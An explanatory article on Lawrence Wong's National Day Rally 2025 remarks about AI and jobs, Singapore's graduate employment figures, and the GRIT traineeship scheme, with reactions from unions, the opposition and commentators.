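# Lawrence Wong's National Day Rally 2025 remarks on AI, jobs and young workers

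## The rally and the graduate job market before August 2025

The National Day Rally is a televised policy speech that Singapore's Prime Minister gives every August, in Malay, Mandarin and English, soon after the country's National Day on the 9th. Lawrence Wong gave the 2025 speech on 17 August. He discussed artificial intelligence and jobs in one passage, and in another he addressed new graduates' worries about finding work and announced government-funded traineeships for them. Universities had already reported a fall in graduate employment that February, the traineeships had a precedent from the Covid-19 pandemic, and Wong had answered a question about AI and graduates' jobs less than three weeks before the speech.

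The National Day Rally began on 8 August 1966, when Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first Prime Minister, spoke privately to a group of community leaders. The media received the text two weeks later. Lee made the rally a live broadcast in 1971 because he wanted the wider public to know the reasons for the government's actions, according to SG101's *#TIL National Day Rally* (2022), a government history page. The first speech lasted about 37 minutes, while recent ones can last for hours and include slides and video. The government has cancelled the rally only once, in 2020, because of the pandemic. The National Library Board (2004) describes the rally and the shorter National Day Message as the yearly occasion when the Prime Minister reviews the government's performance and sets out the country's challenges and direction.

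Announcements at the rally matter largely because the prime minister can usually carry them out. The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed for six decades. Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong suggested district councils at the 1996 rally, and all nine were running by the end of 1997. *Singapore's National Day Rally speech* (2007), an article in the *Journal of Contemporary Asia*, takes a more critical view. It examines the first rallies of three prime ministers and argues that the PAP uses them to hold together classes that globalisation is pulling apart. It concludes that the speeches have divided as much as they have united. The article is much older than Wong's premiership, but its account fits a prime minister who has to urge workers to welcome AI while promising to protect them from it.

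Wong took office on 15 May 2024 and spoke at the ceremony as both Prime Minister and Minister for Finance, according to *PM Lawrence Wong at the Swearing-In Ceremony (May 2024)*. In his first general election as leader, on 3 May 2025, the PAP won 87 of 97 seats (Heijmans, 2025) with 65.6% of the vote (Yasmin, 2025). The August speech was his second rally as Prime Minister and his first since that win. He had also helped to prepare the 2005 rally as principal private secretary to the then Prime Minister, Lee Hsien Loong.

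### Unions, districts, training credits and a tariff taskforce

Singapore's government makes most labour policy together with unions and employers, an arrangement officials call tripartism. The Ministry of Manpower's *What is tripartism* lists the partners as the ministry, the Singapore National Employers Federation and the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC), the country's union federation. NTUC had more than 1.4 million members in April 2025, according to HSEU's *Labour Chief* (2025). It has close ties to the ruling People's Action Party, and was formed by the unions that stayed with the party when it split in 1961. *DPM Heng Swee Keat at May Day Rally 2019* (Heng, 2019) approvingly quotes NTUC's founding secretary-general, who called the party and NTUC "wings of the same political movement". Because of these ties, NTUC's backing for a government jobs scheme is weak evidence that the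 scheme is good.

NTUC's unions also work with employers on job redesign, through committees inside companies. Job redesign means changing the tasks in a job so that a worker uses or supervises new technology instead of losing the job to it. Gan (2025), in *DPM Gan Kim Yong at the NTUC Ordinary Delegates Conference 2025*, put the number of these committees at more than 3,700. This figure does not show how many jobs the committees have changed.

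The district bodies that Goh proposed in 1996 are the Community Development Councils (CDCs), each led by a mayor. In 2001 the government merged the nine councils into five and gave them employment assistance to run, including training and career counselling. According to the Community Development Councils' *History and Milestones*, that work went back to a central ministry in 2013, and in recent years the councils have handed out shopping vouchers to households. At the rally, Wong asked them to match residents with nearby jobs, a task similar to the employment work they did until 2013.

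SkillsFuture, the national training programme, has given Singaporeans credits for courses since the 2015 budget. Its largest recent addition, the SkillsFuture Level-Up Programme, is for people aged 40 and above. The Ministry of Finance's *Annex D-1* lists three parts: a $4,000 credit, a subsidy for taking another full-time diploma, and an allowance for those who leave work to train. The credit became available in May 2024, and a little over 28,000 people had used it by the end of that year, according to the Ministry of Education (2025). Another scheme, SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support, pays temporary financial support to people who lose their jobs. Neither scheme was aimed at a 24-year-old who had just graduated and never held a job.

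The newest body was the Singapore Economic Resilience Taskforce, which Wong announced on 8 April 2025 in response to US tariffs. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong led it, and its members included ministers and the heads of NTUC, the employers' federation and the Singapore Business Federation. Young workers were on its agenda from the first meeting. In the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Singapore Economic Resilience Taskforce (SERT) to Support Businesses and Workers* (2025), a joint statement of 16 April, the business federation's vice-chairman said firms were holding back hiring, and NTUC's secretary-general, Ng Chee Meng, asked for help with "job creation for our youths". Everyone quoted in the statement was discussing trade, and none of them mentioned AI.

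On 4 August Gan widened the work into an Economic Strategy Review with five committees, including ones for technology and innovation, human capital, and managing the effects of restructuring. He promised a final report by mid-2026, according to Mothership's *S'pore govt to embark on economic strategy review* (2025). Mothership's *S'pore govt-funded traineeship to offer up to 800 roles* (2025) later reported that the traineeships came out of discussions under the same taskforce, so they began as part of the response to tariffs.

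### What the graduate survey found

The main source on new graduates' jobs is the Joint Autonomous Universities Graduate Employment Survey, which Singapore's six publicly supported autonomous universities run each year. Five of them ask graduates of full-time courses what they were doing on 1 November, about six months after their final examinations. The sixth, the Singapore Institute of Technology, has a different calendar and surveys its graduates in March. The five published their 2024 results on 24 February 2025, in a joint release available as SUSS's *Higher Salaries for University Graduates Despite Uncertainties in the Global Economy* (2025). About 12,500 graduates responded, or 73.3% of those surveyed.

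| Share of graduates in the labour force | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time permanent work | 84.1% | 79.5% |
| Part-time or temporary work | 4% | 6% |
| Freelancing | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| No job yet (the remainder) | 10.4% | 12.9% |
| Median monthly pay, full-time permanent | $4,317 | $4,500 |

In the table, "full-time permanent" means at least 35 hours a week in a job that is not temporary, including contracts of a year or more. The percentages leave out anyone who was neither working nor looking for work, such as graduates who had gone on to further study. The last group includes people who had accepted an offer but not yet started.

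Full-time permanent employment fell by 4.6 percentage points. The share of graduates without a job rose by 2.5 points, and an increase in part-time and temporary work accounted for nearly all the rest of the fall. Most graduates doing part-time or temporary work said it was their own choice. About 1,400 of the roughly 11,100 respondents in the labour force had no job on the survey date. This was a real but limited deterioration within one year, and graduates who found permanent work earned more than the previous class.

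Graduates of private colleges did much worse. In a separate survey reported by Mothership (2025), only 46.4% were in full-time employment, down from 58.7% a year earlier, while the share in part-time or temporary work rose from 18.9% to 24.2%. Public debate mostly focused on the university figures.

Five members of Parliament, including the Leader of the Opposition, Pritam Singh, asked the government to explain the fall. The Ministry of Education's reply of 7 March, *Joint Autonomous Universities Graduate Employment Survey 2024* (2025), attributed it to the business cycle. Hiring had been unusually strong in 2021 and 2022 as the country came out of the pandemic, but in 2024 employers had fewer vacancies and some graduates took longer to settle on a job. The ministry said the rates had been broadly stable over a decade. It also promised to monitor longer-term trends, such as graduates' changing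 preferences and higher salary expectations. The reply did not mention AI, which was also not among the main explanations in the press. *Fewer fresh uni grads find full-time work, but they get higher pay* (Chan, 2025), a *Straits Times* report, gave global uncertainty and a skills mismatch as possible reasons.

By July the discussion had extended to AI. Patrick Tay, a PAP member of Parliament from the labour movement and one of the five who had asked about the survey in March, said that graduate unemployment could worsen in 2025 because of US tariffs, "compounded by the pace of AI". The remark appeared on the party's own site, in Petir's *PAP MPs working to ensure good jobs for S’pore’s fresh graduates* (2025). Tay did not estimate how many entry-level jobs AI had removed or would remove.

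The graduate survey's published indicators cover whether graduates have jobs, what kind and at what pay, but not why employers did not hire them, so the survey could not show whether AI was a cause. One detail in the 2024 results is weak evidence against the idea that AI was already keeping beginners out of work. Information and digital technologies, the courses whose graduates might seem most exposed to software that writes code, ranked among the three fields with the highest share in full-time permanent work. But that ranking covers a single year, and a field can rank high even as its own share falls.

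Even after the rally, the official position had moved only slightly. In *Combined Oral Answers to PQs on Graduate Employment* (2025), its replies to parliamentary questions that September, the Ministry of Manpower listed concern about AI taking entry-level jobs among the things adding to graduates' anxieties. It did not list AI as a cause of lower employment, and it reported that the 2025 cohort was so far finding work slightly faster than the one before. The fall in graduate employment in 2024 was well measured and the worry about AI was real, but no minister or MP in these exchanges had a figure connecting the two.

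### SGUnited Traineeships

Singapore had used traineeships once before to help graduates through a bad job market. The SGUnited Traineeships Programme opened on 1 June 2020, early in the pandemic, for recent graduates of universities, polytechnics and the Institute of Technical Education (ITE), the country's vocational college. Trainees spent up to 12 months with a company or public body and received a monthly allowance, of which the state paid 80% and the host 20%. The Ministry of Manpower's *$100 Million Set Aside to Provide Graduates with Traineeship Opportunities* (2020) set an initial target of up to 8,000 places. Hosts had to submit a development plan for approval before they could advertise traineeships.

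The scheme's target quickly rose to 25,000 places, and the government later extended the scheme to traineeships starting by the end of March 2022 but cut new ones to six months, according to DollarsAndSense, a personal finance site. Josephine Teo, then Minister for Manpower, told Parliament that the traineeships did not automatically turn into permanent jobs, but that she hoped companies would hire the trainees who suited them.

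The Ministry of Manpower said in its September 2025 answers that close to 90% of trainees were in regular employment within six months of finishing. Those with degrees started on a median of close to $3,400 a month, about 8% less than the $3,700 in the 2020 graduate survey. The ministry warned that the two pay figures "are not directly comparable" because the groups differ in their make-up, so the gap does not show whether traineeships held down pay.

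The 90% figure also needs careful interpretation, because its six months began at the end of a traineeship that could have lasted a year, whereas the university survey is taken six months after final examinations. Former trainees were also looking for jobs during the strong recovery of 2021 and 2022, which the education ministry used to explain why later figures looked weak. Many would presumably have found work anyway. The figure shows that most trainees ended up in jobs, but without a comparison group of similar graduates who did not take part, it does not show how much the traineeship contributed.

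### Wong on AI and jobs in the weeks before the rally

On 29 July 2025 Wong took questions at a conference held by the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore think tank, and the Singapore Business Federation. The official transcript is *PM Lawrence Wong's Dialogue at the IPS-SBF Conference* (2025). Tommy Koh, a veteran diplomat, asked whether Singapore was ready for new technologies and what it could do for people who would not benefit from them. He added that university graduates were already having difficulty getting jobs.

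Wong began with the economy. He called AI a general-purpose technology, like computers or the internet, and argued that countries that spread such a technology widely gain more than those that invent it. German chemists led their field at the start of the twentieth century, he said, but the Americans trained chemical engineers in large numbers and built the industry. He said Singapore was small enough to bring AI into use "company by company", and that most people had so far used it only as they use Google.

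Then he turned to jobs. In every earlier wave of technology some jobs had disappeared, others had changed and new ones had appeared, usually better paid. He did not rest on that record:

> But this is not an economic law. This is just historical fact

Wong said people had good reason to be concerned because AI could do so many of the things that humans do. He said Singapore had to adopt it but could choose how. Government, employers and unions, he said, could talk before a technology arrived in a workplace, redesign the jobs, retrain the workers and set the pace of change. He said the country should "not just rush headlong into AI" and that the technology should benefit workers, not replace them.

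This answer was franker than politicians often give on the subject, and its most interesting part is the doubt about history, but it was incomplete. Wong called the worry real "not just with young people, but with workers everywhere", and did not directly address Koh's remark about graduates. He did not say whether AI was causing their difficulties, and he announced nothing for them. His remedy, redesigning jobs and retraining the people in them, works best for someone who already has a job. When he said in the same session that Singaporeans "always remain at the centre of everything we do", he was talking about limits on foreign workers and property buyers.

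Three days later MyCareersFuture, the government's jobs portal, republished the answer as *How Technology Will Help, Not Hinder, Young Singaporeans in the Job Market* (2025). This version omits the history of the chemical industry, adds links to career services, and places the passage on jobs under a heading about "fresh graduates and young Singaporeans". It keeps Wong's line about economic laws, but a reader who saw only the title would think he had promised that technology would help young Singaporeans in the job market, which he had been careful not to do.

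His televised message on 8 August, the eve of National Day, *National Day Message 2025*, was shorter and blunter on the subject. Wong said that Singapore had to embrace AI and robotics to stay competitive and that "There will be disruption." He said not everyone would find the change easy, but no one would face it alone. He cited the taskforce's measures for businesses and the payments for people who had lost their jobs as evidence of support, but did not mention graduates.

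## What Wong said on 17 August 2025

Wong spoke at the headquarters of the Institute of Technical Education, first in Malay, then in Mandarin and finally, at much greater length, in English. Only the English speech dealt with AI. The Malay speech, Wong's *National Day Rally 2025 (Malay)* (2025), was mostly about the Malay/Muslim community's businesses, schools and heritage. In it, he mentioned employment once, in a list with education and health, and said nothing about graduates looking for work.

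In *National Day Rally 2025 (Mandarin)* (2025), Wong said Singaporeans were "even more fearful that their jobs would be on the line", and he attributed this fear to US tariffs and the growing tension between the United States and China. He mentioned technology only as one of the fields in which the two powers compete, and said nothing about AI. In response to these threats, he offered shopping vouchers, which he called temporary, and pointed to the Economic Resilience Taskforce's search for a new strategy.

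### The case for adopting AI

The English speech, published as Wong's *National Day Rally 2025* (2025), also began with tariffs. The United States had kept its rate on Singapore at 10%, the lowest any country could get, but nobody knew whether it would last. Wong said the change in world trade was permanent and that Singapore needed a new economic blueprint. He then singled out innovation and technology as the priority for raising productivity further. He therefore introduced AI as part of the answer to a harsher trading world, well before he discussed it as a threat to jobs.

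Wong argued from Singapore's history that the speed at which a whole economy adopts a new technology matters at least as much as research. In the 1980s the government ran a national computerisation drive that trained workers as well as children, and Wong took his first computer class at a community centre in Marine Parade. The internet followed in the 1990s. Each time, he said, the country adapted and "lifted our whole country up". He gave no figures for the jobs that either technology destroyed or created.

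To show how fast AI was moving, he said that five years earlier it could not reliably solve basic mathematics problems, but that in 2025 it had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. He did not name a system, but Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think fits his description. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The Olympiad's coordinators graded it. A year earlier, the company's systems had reached only silver, after two to three days of computing and with experts translating the problems. The example was well chosen, but it also weakens the comparison with the 1980s, because the faster a technology improves, the less time there is to retrain people for it.

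Most of his examples of AI at work were modest. Government call centres used it to transcribe calls in all four official languages and summarise them in English, so officers no longer had to write up each conversation. GE Vernova, an American energy company, used it to find faults in turbine parts at its repair centre in Singapore. According to Noon's *Onward Singapore!*, an article on the company's own site, software examines detailed images of a part and alerts a human operator, who makes the diagnosis, to anything odd. The centre's managing director estimated that this would cut diagnosis from several hours to minutes. He also expected the workforce to grow to about 600, from some 250 technical experts in 2019.

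Wong's example of a smaller business was Q&M Dental, a chain of clinics. Its software marks possible fillings, impacted teeth and decay on an X-ray in under a minute. Charting a patient's teeth by hand takes five to ten minutes, according to AI Singapore (2023), the national AI programme. Wong added that the dentist still checks the result and chooses the treatment. In all of these cases, AI takes over only part of a person's job.

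### "Even entire jobs"

Then he turned to the workers. Many jobs would evolve, Wong said, "some jobs will disappear", and new ones would take their place. Earlier technologies had been disruptive too, but people had moved up to more skilled and better-paid work. He went on to the obvious objection:

> Many worry that this time things will be different.

The reason, he said, was that AI could do more than help people at work. It could replace many tasks, "even entire jobs".

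"I understand these concerns," he said, much as he had in Mandarin about tariffs. He assured people that "Singaporeans will always be at the centre of everything we do" rather than arguing that their concerns were wrong. He said the country would "not just rush headlong" into new technology, and that the government would work with NTUC and its unions, redesign jobs, and equip every worker.

Much of this came from his answer to Tommy Koh in July. In that answer, Wong himself said that the good record of past technologies was not an economic law, but at the rally he attributed the doubt to the "many" who worry. His line about Singaporeans at the centre had concerned foreign workers and property buyers in July, and at the rally it became a promise about AI. He had been blunter than on either occasion in his February Budget speech, which is on the government's Singapore Budget site. He said then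 that the government could not stop waves of innovation, "Nor can we save every job."

The assurance is also hard to reconcile with the argument before it. If the speed of adoption across the economy matters most, a promise not to rush needs a rule for how fast is too fast and who may slow an employer down. Wong named the people the government would consult but did not say what would happen when a firm and its union disagreed.

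Wong cited PSA, which runs Singapore's main container port, as evidence that job redesign works. PSA had retrained crane operators to supervise several cranes and vehicles remotely, and Wong said this made the work safer and better paid, and the company much more productive. *Ports and planes*, a sponsored article from PSA's owner, the state investment company Temasek, follows one such operator, Syed Mohamed Ali, who joined in 1994. He recalls climbing a 38-metre crane to move about 200 containers a shift, and now plans training and staffing from an air-conditioned control centre. Temasek would naturally feature someone for whom the change went well, but there is no reason to doubt his account. PSA's chief executive said that more than 100 experienced employees learn new skills and move to different roles each year.

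Ali's career doesn't show how a newcomer gets a first job at PSA, and automation may even make that harder. *Sea Transport ITM Future Ready Maritime Workforce*, a plan for port workers from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, describes crane operators moving from running one crane at a time to remotely supervising up to five. With a fixed number of cranes, the port could need as few as a fifth of the operators, and the gentlest way to make that cut would be to keep existing staff and hire fewer beginners. But the number of cranes is not fixed, because the new port at Tuas is due to grow from 11 berths to 66 by the 2040s. Part of Ali's job is also to train younger operators, so PSA was still hiring some. Wong did not give the number of entry-level jobs before and after automation, which would be needed to tell whether they had declined.

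### The jobs he did not name

He also did not estimate how many jobs would change or vanish, say which occupations were most at risk, or suggest when this would happen. Some of this information existed. *Impact of AI on Singapore's Labor Market* (Khan, 2024), an International Monetary Fund paper, gave each occupation two scores. "Exposure" is how much AI could be used for the abilities the job needs. "Complementarity" is the likelihood that AI would support the worker instead of replacing them, judged by factors such as how serious a mistake would be and how much training the job takes. A score counts as high if it is above the median for all occupations.

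By this method, about 77% of Singapore's employed residents were in highly exposed occupations in 2022, compared with an estimated 60% across advanced economies. Half of them were in jobs where AI was more likely to help. The other half, 38.6% of all employed residents, were in jobs with low complementarity, where Khan saw a greater risk of replacement. This group included clerical workers and professionals in business, administration and information technology. The scores do not forecast job losses, because they measure what AI could do in a job, not what employers will decide to do with it.

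Judging by Khan's list, most of Wong's examples seem to be jobs that AI is less likely to threaten. Khan put health professionals, who would include dentists, in the group that AI should help, and machine operators and craft workers among the less exposed. Of the people Wong described using AI at work, only the call-centre officers seem to belong to the group at greater risk, and he described AI as reducing their paperwork. Singapore Management University's *Measuring AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) scored the tasks in real job postings by how well current AI could do them, and similarly found that higher-skilled white-collar jobs were the most exposed. Those are the jobs most graduates want, and Wong's port crane example is a poor guide to how AI will affect them.

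### Measures for workers

Wong said the government's first priority was "jobs, jobs, and jobs". He then presented four measures, three of which were not as new as they sounded.

| Measure | Terms Wong gave | What the government had already said |
|---|---|---|
| Career fairs | More of them inside tertiary institutions, so that new graduates meet employers early | In July, that institutions were already holding more |
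| CDC job matching | A new scheme at town level, with details to come from the mayors | In February, that local job matching would spread to all CDCs |
| Training allowance | Part of the Level-Up allowance payable for part-time courses | In February, $300 a month from early 2026 |
| Level-Up courses | More courses from industry leaders and private providers | Nothing in the Budget speech's section on workers |

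Wong made the February promises himself, in the Singapore Budget speech. He said there that the North East CDC already ran job placement centres and that the plan was to copy them elsewhere. The remark about career fairs comes from *Transcript of soundbite by Minister of State for Trade and Industry* (2025), published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry. Repeating earlier announcements is normal in a speech for a national audience, most of whom will not have read the Budget. But Wong presented the part-time allowance as something the government could now do because it had enough experience with the programme, though he had promised it six months earlier.

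Wong gave sums only for the Level-Up Programme. Besides the $4,000 credit, people aged 40 and above could draw an allowance of up to $3,000 a month for up to 24 months while studying full-time. The allowance is half of a person's average income over the previous year (Singapore Ministry of Education, *Career Impact of SkillsFuture Credits, Mid-Career Training Allowance and Level-Up Programme*, 2025), so only someone who had averaged $6,000 a month or more would get the full amount.

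Wong said the programme was "off to a good start". More than 36,000 people had used the credit in its first year, which shows demand for courses but not whether they led to work. In one set of courses, for people changing careers, about 55% of almost 4,300 previously unemployed trainees found a job within six months of finishing, according to Singapore's Ministry of Education. The ministry said training alone "cannot guarantee jobs".

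Wong's success story was Vinoth Nanda Kumaran, 41, who had used SkillsFuture credits for a diploma in data engineering and now worked as a business intelligence developer at a university. The government's summary of the speech, MyCareersFuture's *NDR 2025* (2025), adds that Vinoth had lost a logistics job and driven a private-hire car for five years. His story is encouraging, though data work is probably closer to Khan's riskier group than driving is.

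None of this money was for new graduates. When asked in Parliament that September why the allowance started at age 40, Singapore's Ministry of Education said that older workers had qualified long ago and had more to lose by taking time off to study. Younger people had subsidies of up to 70% of course fees, and $500 in credit when they turned 25. The career fairs were therefore the only measure in the AI and jobs passage meant specifically for graduates.

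### AI in the passage on the young

In the part of the speech about young people, Wong discussed AI mainly in relation to education. After discussing vaping and screen time, he told of a teacher whose students' essays had improved almost overnight because they were using ChatGPT. The fear was that students would take short cuts and "never learn to think for themselves". The teacher had the class criticise the AI's essays and improve on them rather than banning the tool, and Wong presented this as the right response. Another teacher had built a chatbot for primary-school pupils to practise Mandarin.

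Wong wanted older students to learn skills as well as caution. Universities and colleges were teaching students in every discipline, not only computing and engineering, to build and use AI models for problems in their own fields. But he said that qualities machines could not replicate, such as character and empathy, were what really mattered in an age of AI.

He brought up AI as a threat to young people's work only once in this part. He had asked two design students at Temasek Polytechnic, Faith Phang and Mohammed Noah Khan, whether they worried that AI might replace them. They said no, because it could not replace the creativity and heart they put into their designs. "Good on you!" he told them, and called this the mindset that would set them apart. The students' confidence does not show how many designers firms will hire, and he had just said that AI might replace entire jobs.

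### The traineeship promise

Wong later said that many were worried about finding jobs after graduation, "especially with the current economic uncertainty". He recalled that during Covid many companies had stopped hiring full-time staff, but some were willing to take trainees, who received an allowance and kept their skills sharp until the economy recovered. He gave the example of Syainda Abdul Halil, who graduated from Nanyang Polytechnic in 2021 and took a traineeship at JPMorgan Chase. The bank then hired her full-time and had recently promoted her to associate technology project manager. She had also married a fellow trainee, and both were in the audience.

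The government would therefore fund a new traineeship programme for ITE, polytechnic and university graduates. It would start small, and the government would expand it "if the economy worsens". The taskforce would give details soon. Wong did not say how many places there would be, what trainees would receive or when they could apply.

He did not mention AI in this passage. The closest link is a sentence referring back to his earlier remarks on growing the economy and creating good jobs, and those remarks included AI. Mothership's *S'pore govt to fund traineeships for ITE, polytechnic & university graduates* (2025), a report on the speech, followed his framing of the promise, citing the uncertain economy and leaving AI out.

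The history of the idea supports that reading. In May the taskforce's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, was asked about firms that prefer experienced staff in a slowdown. He was talking about tariffs when he said the taskforce would urge these firms to take a graduate "as a trainee, as an intern", as reported in Mothership's *DPM Gan encourages fresh graduates to keep options open amid economic uncertainties* (2025). In July the taskforce said that entry-level vacancies were steady and that 2025 graduates were finding work at about the same rate as the previous year's, in *Singapore Economic Resilience Taskforce Announces Targeted Measures to Support Businesses and Workers* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry. That statement does not mention AI either.

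Wong had some reason to keep the two subjects apart, because the evidence linking them was weak. Khan found that half of workers aged 15 to 24 were in occupations with high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it. But he warned that workers that age are typically students in casual or part-time jobs, and he cited research in which AI helped inexperienced workers do better. Little can be inferred from his figures about 25-year-olds with degrees.

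Traineeships like those offered during Covid keep trainees employable until normal hiring resumes. If AI were permanently reducing the work that firms give to beginners, normal hiring might not resume. Trainees could still gain from the experience, especially if employers wanted people who already had some. But if the economy kept growing while firms handed junior work to AI, the condition Wong set for expanding the programme would never be met.

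## The traineeship scheme and the reaction, August to September 2025

Tan See Leng, the Minister for Manpower, gave details of the traineeships on 22 August, five days after the speech. The scheme was now called GRaduate Industry Traineeships (GRIT), and its public-sector branch was GRIT@Gov. Tan said most new graduates were finding full-time work, but Mothership reported two reasons he gave for helping them anyway. The economy was turbulent, and many employers wanted years of experience, which beginners could not get until somebody took them on. AI was not among the reasons reported.

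### GRIT's terms

The scheme offered up to 800 places of three to six months each, with applications opening in October. Trainees would receive $1,800 to $2,400 a month, according to *GRaduate Industry Traineeships (GRIT) and GRIT@Gov Programmes* (2025) by Workforce Singapore, the state agency that runs the private-sector branch. The government would pay 70% of this, and the host company or public agency would pay 30%. Tan told Parliament a month later that 500 of the places were in the private sector and 300 in the public sector.

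A company's share came to only $540 to $720 a month per trainee, compared with a median monthly starting salary of $4,500 for university graduates in permanent full-time work. If all 800 trainees stayed for six months at the top rate, the government's 70% share would cost only about $8 million.

Citizens and permanent residents could apply if they had graduated in 2024 or 2025 from ITE, a polytechnic or a university, including overseas institutions and private ones, whose graduates had fared much worse than the rest. People who had graduated earlier also qualified if they finished National Service, the compulsory service for young men, in either year. Other people who had graduated before 2024 did not qualify, even if they had been looking for work ever since. The Ministry of Manpower's *Graduate Industry Traineeships (GRIT) Programme for Trainees Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) directed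 them to other schemes and the ordinary job portals.

Workforce Singapore and other agencies would choose the private hosts from growth sectors such as finance, information and communications technology, manufacturing and wholesale trade. The first to come forward were five large companies, Grab, OCBC, Micron, ST Engineering and Sea. They offered roles in data science, business analytics, strategy, digital marketing and engineering. Several of these roles resemble the professional office jobs that Khan's IMF paper rated as more vulnerable to being replaced by AI, but the published terms did not mention AI.

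Trainees were not legally employees. Hosts did not have to provide annual or sick leave, although trainees would have insurance against injury at work. Trainees could leave early for a job elsewhere after giving notice. They could also accept a job from the host, but the traineeship had to end before the employment contract began.

Wong had said the programme would grow if the economy worsened. The ministry's list of questions and answers named a broader set of factors, including economic growth, labour-market indicators such as long-term unemployment, and how new graduates felt about jobs and the economy. In September Tan added that the scheme could also expand if the first places worked well and so created demand for more. It could therefore grow even in a healthy economy, for instance if AI was reducing junior hiring and graduates were losing confidence, although nobody in the government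 described that case.

### How the traineeships became a response to AI

Foreign and local coverage of the speech differed in emphasis. Bloomberg Law's *Singapore Prioritizes Jobs Amid Fragmenting World, Rise of AI* (2025) opens with Wong putting jobs first as the country faced risks from trade barriers and AI. This is accurate but incomplete, because Wong also offered AI as part of the answer to the trade barriers. The fuller version of the report, The Star's *Singapore prioritises jobs amid a fragmenting world and the rise of AI*, mentions the traineeships in the same sentence as Wong's promise to help companies use AI, but does not present one as a response to the other.

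Singapore's outlets gave more weight to Wong's reassurance. The Straits Times mentioned the fear that AI would replace entire jobs, then immediately reported his assurance that workers would benefit. *PM Wong Goes Big on AI in National Day Rally 2025* (2025), a long report on AI in the local weekly Tabla, took the same approach and did not mention the traineeships. *PM pledges people-first approach as Singapore embraces AI*, in the trade publication HRD, also led with the reassurance, but included an NTUC finding that one in three employees worried about their job security because of AI and robotics.

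The ruling party and the government made the most explicit links between AI and the traineeships. Petir's *Building a “we-first” society and much more* (2025), on the party's site, put the traineeships under the heading "Building economic resilience in the face of AI". After Wong's assurance about AI, it introduced job matching with the words "For that reason", and then turned to the traineeships. SG101, the government site, introduced them with the phrase "In a world shaped by AI and new technologies". Anyone who read only these summaries would reasonably have concluded that the government had created the traineeships because of AI, which Wong had not said.

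The opposition Workers' Party discussed AI and the traineeships under separate headings in its statement, but MustShareNews' *WP calls for stronger safeguards for workers in AI-driven economy* (2025) put both under the heading "Preparing for an AI-driven economy".

### The opposition and the unions

The Workers' Party, the largest opposition party, responded on the night of the speech, before the government announced the scheme's terms. In *WP Calls on Government to Engage Widely, Consider All Solutions* (2025), the party supported help for young graduates but warned that companies must not use trainees "only as a source of cheaper, subsidised labour". It asked for clear performance measures and a transparent commitment from companies to consider trainees for permanent jobs. It also wanted trainees to have paid sick leave and safe working conditions. The terms the government announced five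 days later included injury insurance but did not require sick leave.

The party was more pessimistic than Wong about AI. It said new technologies would alter employment permanently and leave many Singaporeans behind. It therefore asked for redundancy insurance, and for mandatory retrenchment benefits at companies with at least 25 employees. Both proposals would help people who had lost their jobs, to whom Wong had offered mainly retraining and job matching, but would do little for graduates who had never been hired. The party also wanted smaller classes and a school curriculum that took more account of the skills employers needed.

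It welcomed the new job matching through the CDCs and wanted it sooner. It said that many residents whom its members had sent to NTUC's employment institute had received career counselling rather than the introductions to employers they needed.

The unions were warmer, as expected given how close their federation, NTUC, is to the ruling party. NTUC's Ng Chee Meng said many workers were thinking about the disruption AI might bring, and hoped NTUC could work with the government and employers to make businesses more productive with it. The Union of Security Employees' *National Day Rally 2025: What Workers Need to Know* (2025) quotes him and other union leaders, including Ardi Amir of the security workers' union, who welcomed AI because the industry was short of staff. Ryan Peh, an 18-year-old ITE student and NTUC youth activist, was the most demanding. He wanted structured mentoring and clear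 routes into long-term careers, "More than just short-term placements".

### Would the traineeships lead to jobs?

Faizal Yahya, a senior research fellow at the Institute of Policy Studies, raised the same worry in a commentary for Channel NewsAsia on 20 August. He wrote that companies were hiring cautiously because costs were rising and demand was uncertain, so they might treat trainees as temporary labour and let them go when the funding ended. Small firms were short of staff and might hesitate to take trainees, especially where AI and automation were rapidly replacing routine roles. Large firms with training departments would then get most of the benefit.

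Faizal's point about AI goes further than anything the government had said about the scheme. Beginners often start with routine work, and paying part of a trainee's allowance does not create such work if software is already doing it. He gave no figures for how often this was happening. His prediction about large firms seemed right two days later, when Tan named the first hosts.

Faizal's main remedy was to reward companies for hiring trainees permanently and to help small firms with shared training, mentors and part of the cost of permanent posts. He also wanted the traineeships tied to biomedical science and quantum computing. The biomedical industry, with more than 24,000 workers, could plausibly absorb some trainees. Quantum computing had only about 350 researchers and doctoral candidates, by his count, and seems unlikely to take many graduates from a vocational college.

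Others disagreed about what a traineeship was worth. NTU Singapore's *News Chat Monday, August 18 @ 8:20am* (2025) summarises a radio discussion in which Leong Chan-Hoong, who studies social cohesion at the university, said the scheme would be more than another internship and would give graduates the experience many jobs require. Batam News Asia's *Graduate Traineeships in Singapore* (2025) reports that Clarence Ching, the founder of Access Singapore, thought it could become "an extended internship" unless it included things like workshops and clear criteria for hiring. No trainee had started yet, so neither man could base his view on results.

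Cindy Lee, who heads the recruitment company Adecco in Singapore, was more hopeful. Interviewed for *Concerned About the Job Market as a Young Worker?* (2025), an article on the government's careers site CareersCompass, she said GRIT could save "thousands" from long-term unemployment, a figure hard to reconcile with the scheme's 800 places. She attributed weak graduate hiring to slow growth and to employers who preferred to wait and see. She also believed AI could automate some entry-level roles while opening up new kinds of work.

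Two columnists in the Straits Times thought AI deserved far more of the blame. Laurel Teo (2025), in *Protecting the Endangered Species Known as Entry-Level Workers*, asked how graduates would learn enough to take senior jobs if AI removed the junior ones. Vikram Khanna (2025), in *For now, AI is devouring jobs. This, too, shall pass*, wrote that AI was already affecting job markets and that new graduates were especially hard hit. He cited the steep fall in full-time work among Singapore's private-college graduates and research from Stanford University. The fall shows that these graduates were struggling, but not that AI was the reason. Teo's question does not depend on that figure and is harder to dismiss.

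Eugene Tan, a law professor at Singapore Management University, called the speech "somewhat of a missed opportunity" in The Business Times' *Amid big AI push, human capability and intelligence must still be relevant* (2025). He objected that Wong had not explained how Singapore would stop AI from undermining its social compact. He argued that companies seeking profit would spread the technology regardless of its effect on people, unless values such as fairness, dignity and public accountability restrained them. He says little about how a government would enforce those values.

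### What graduates thought

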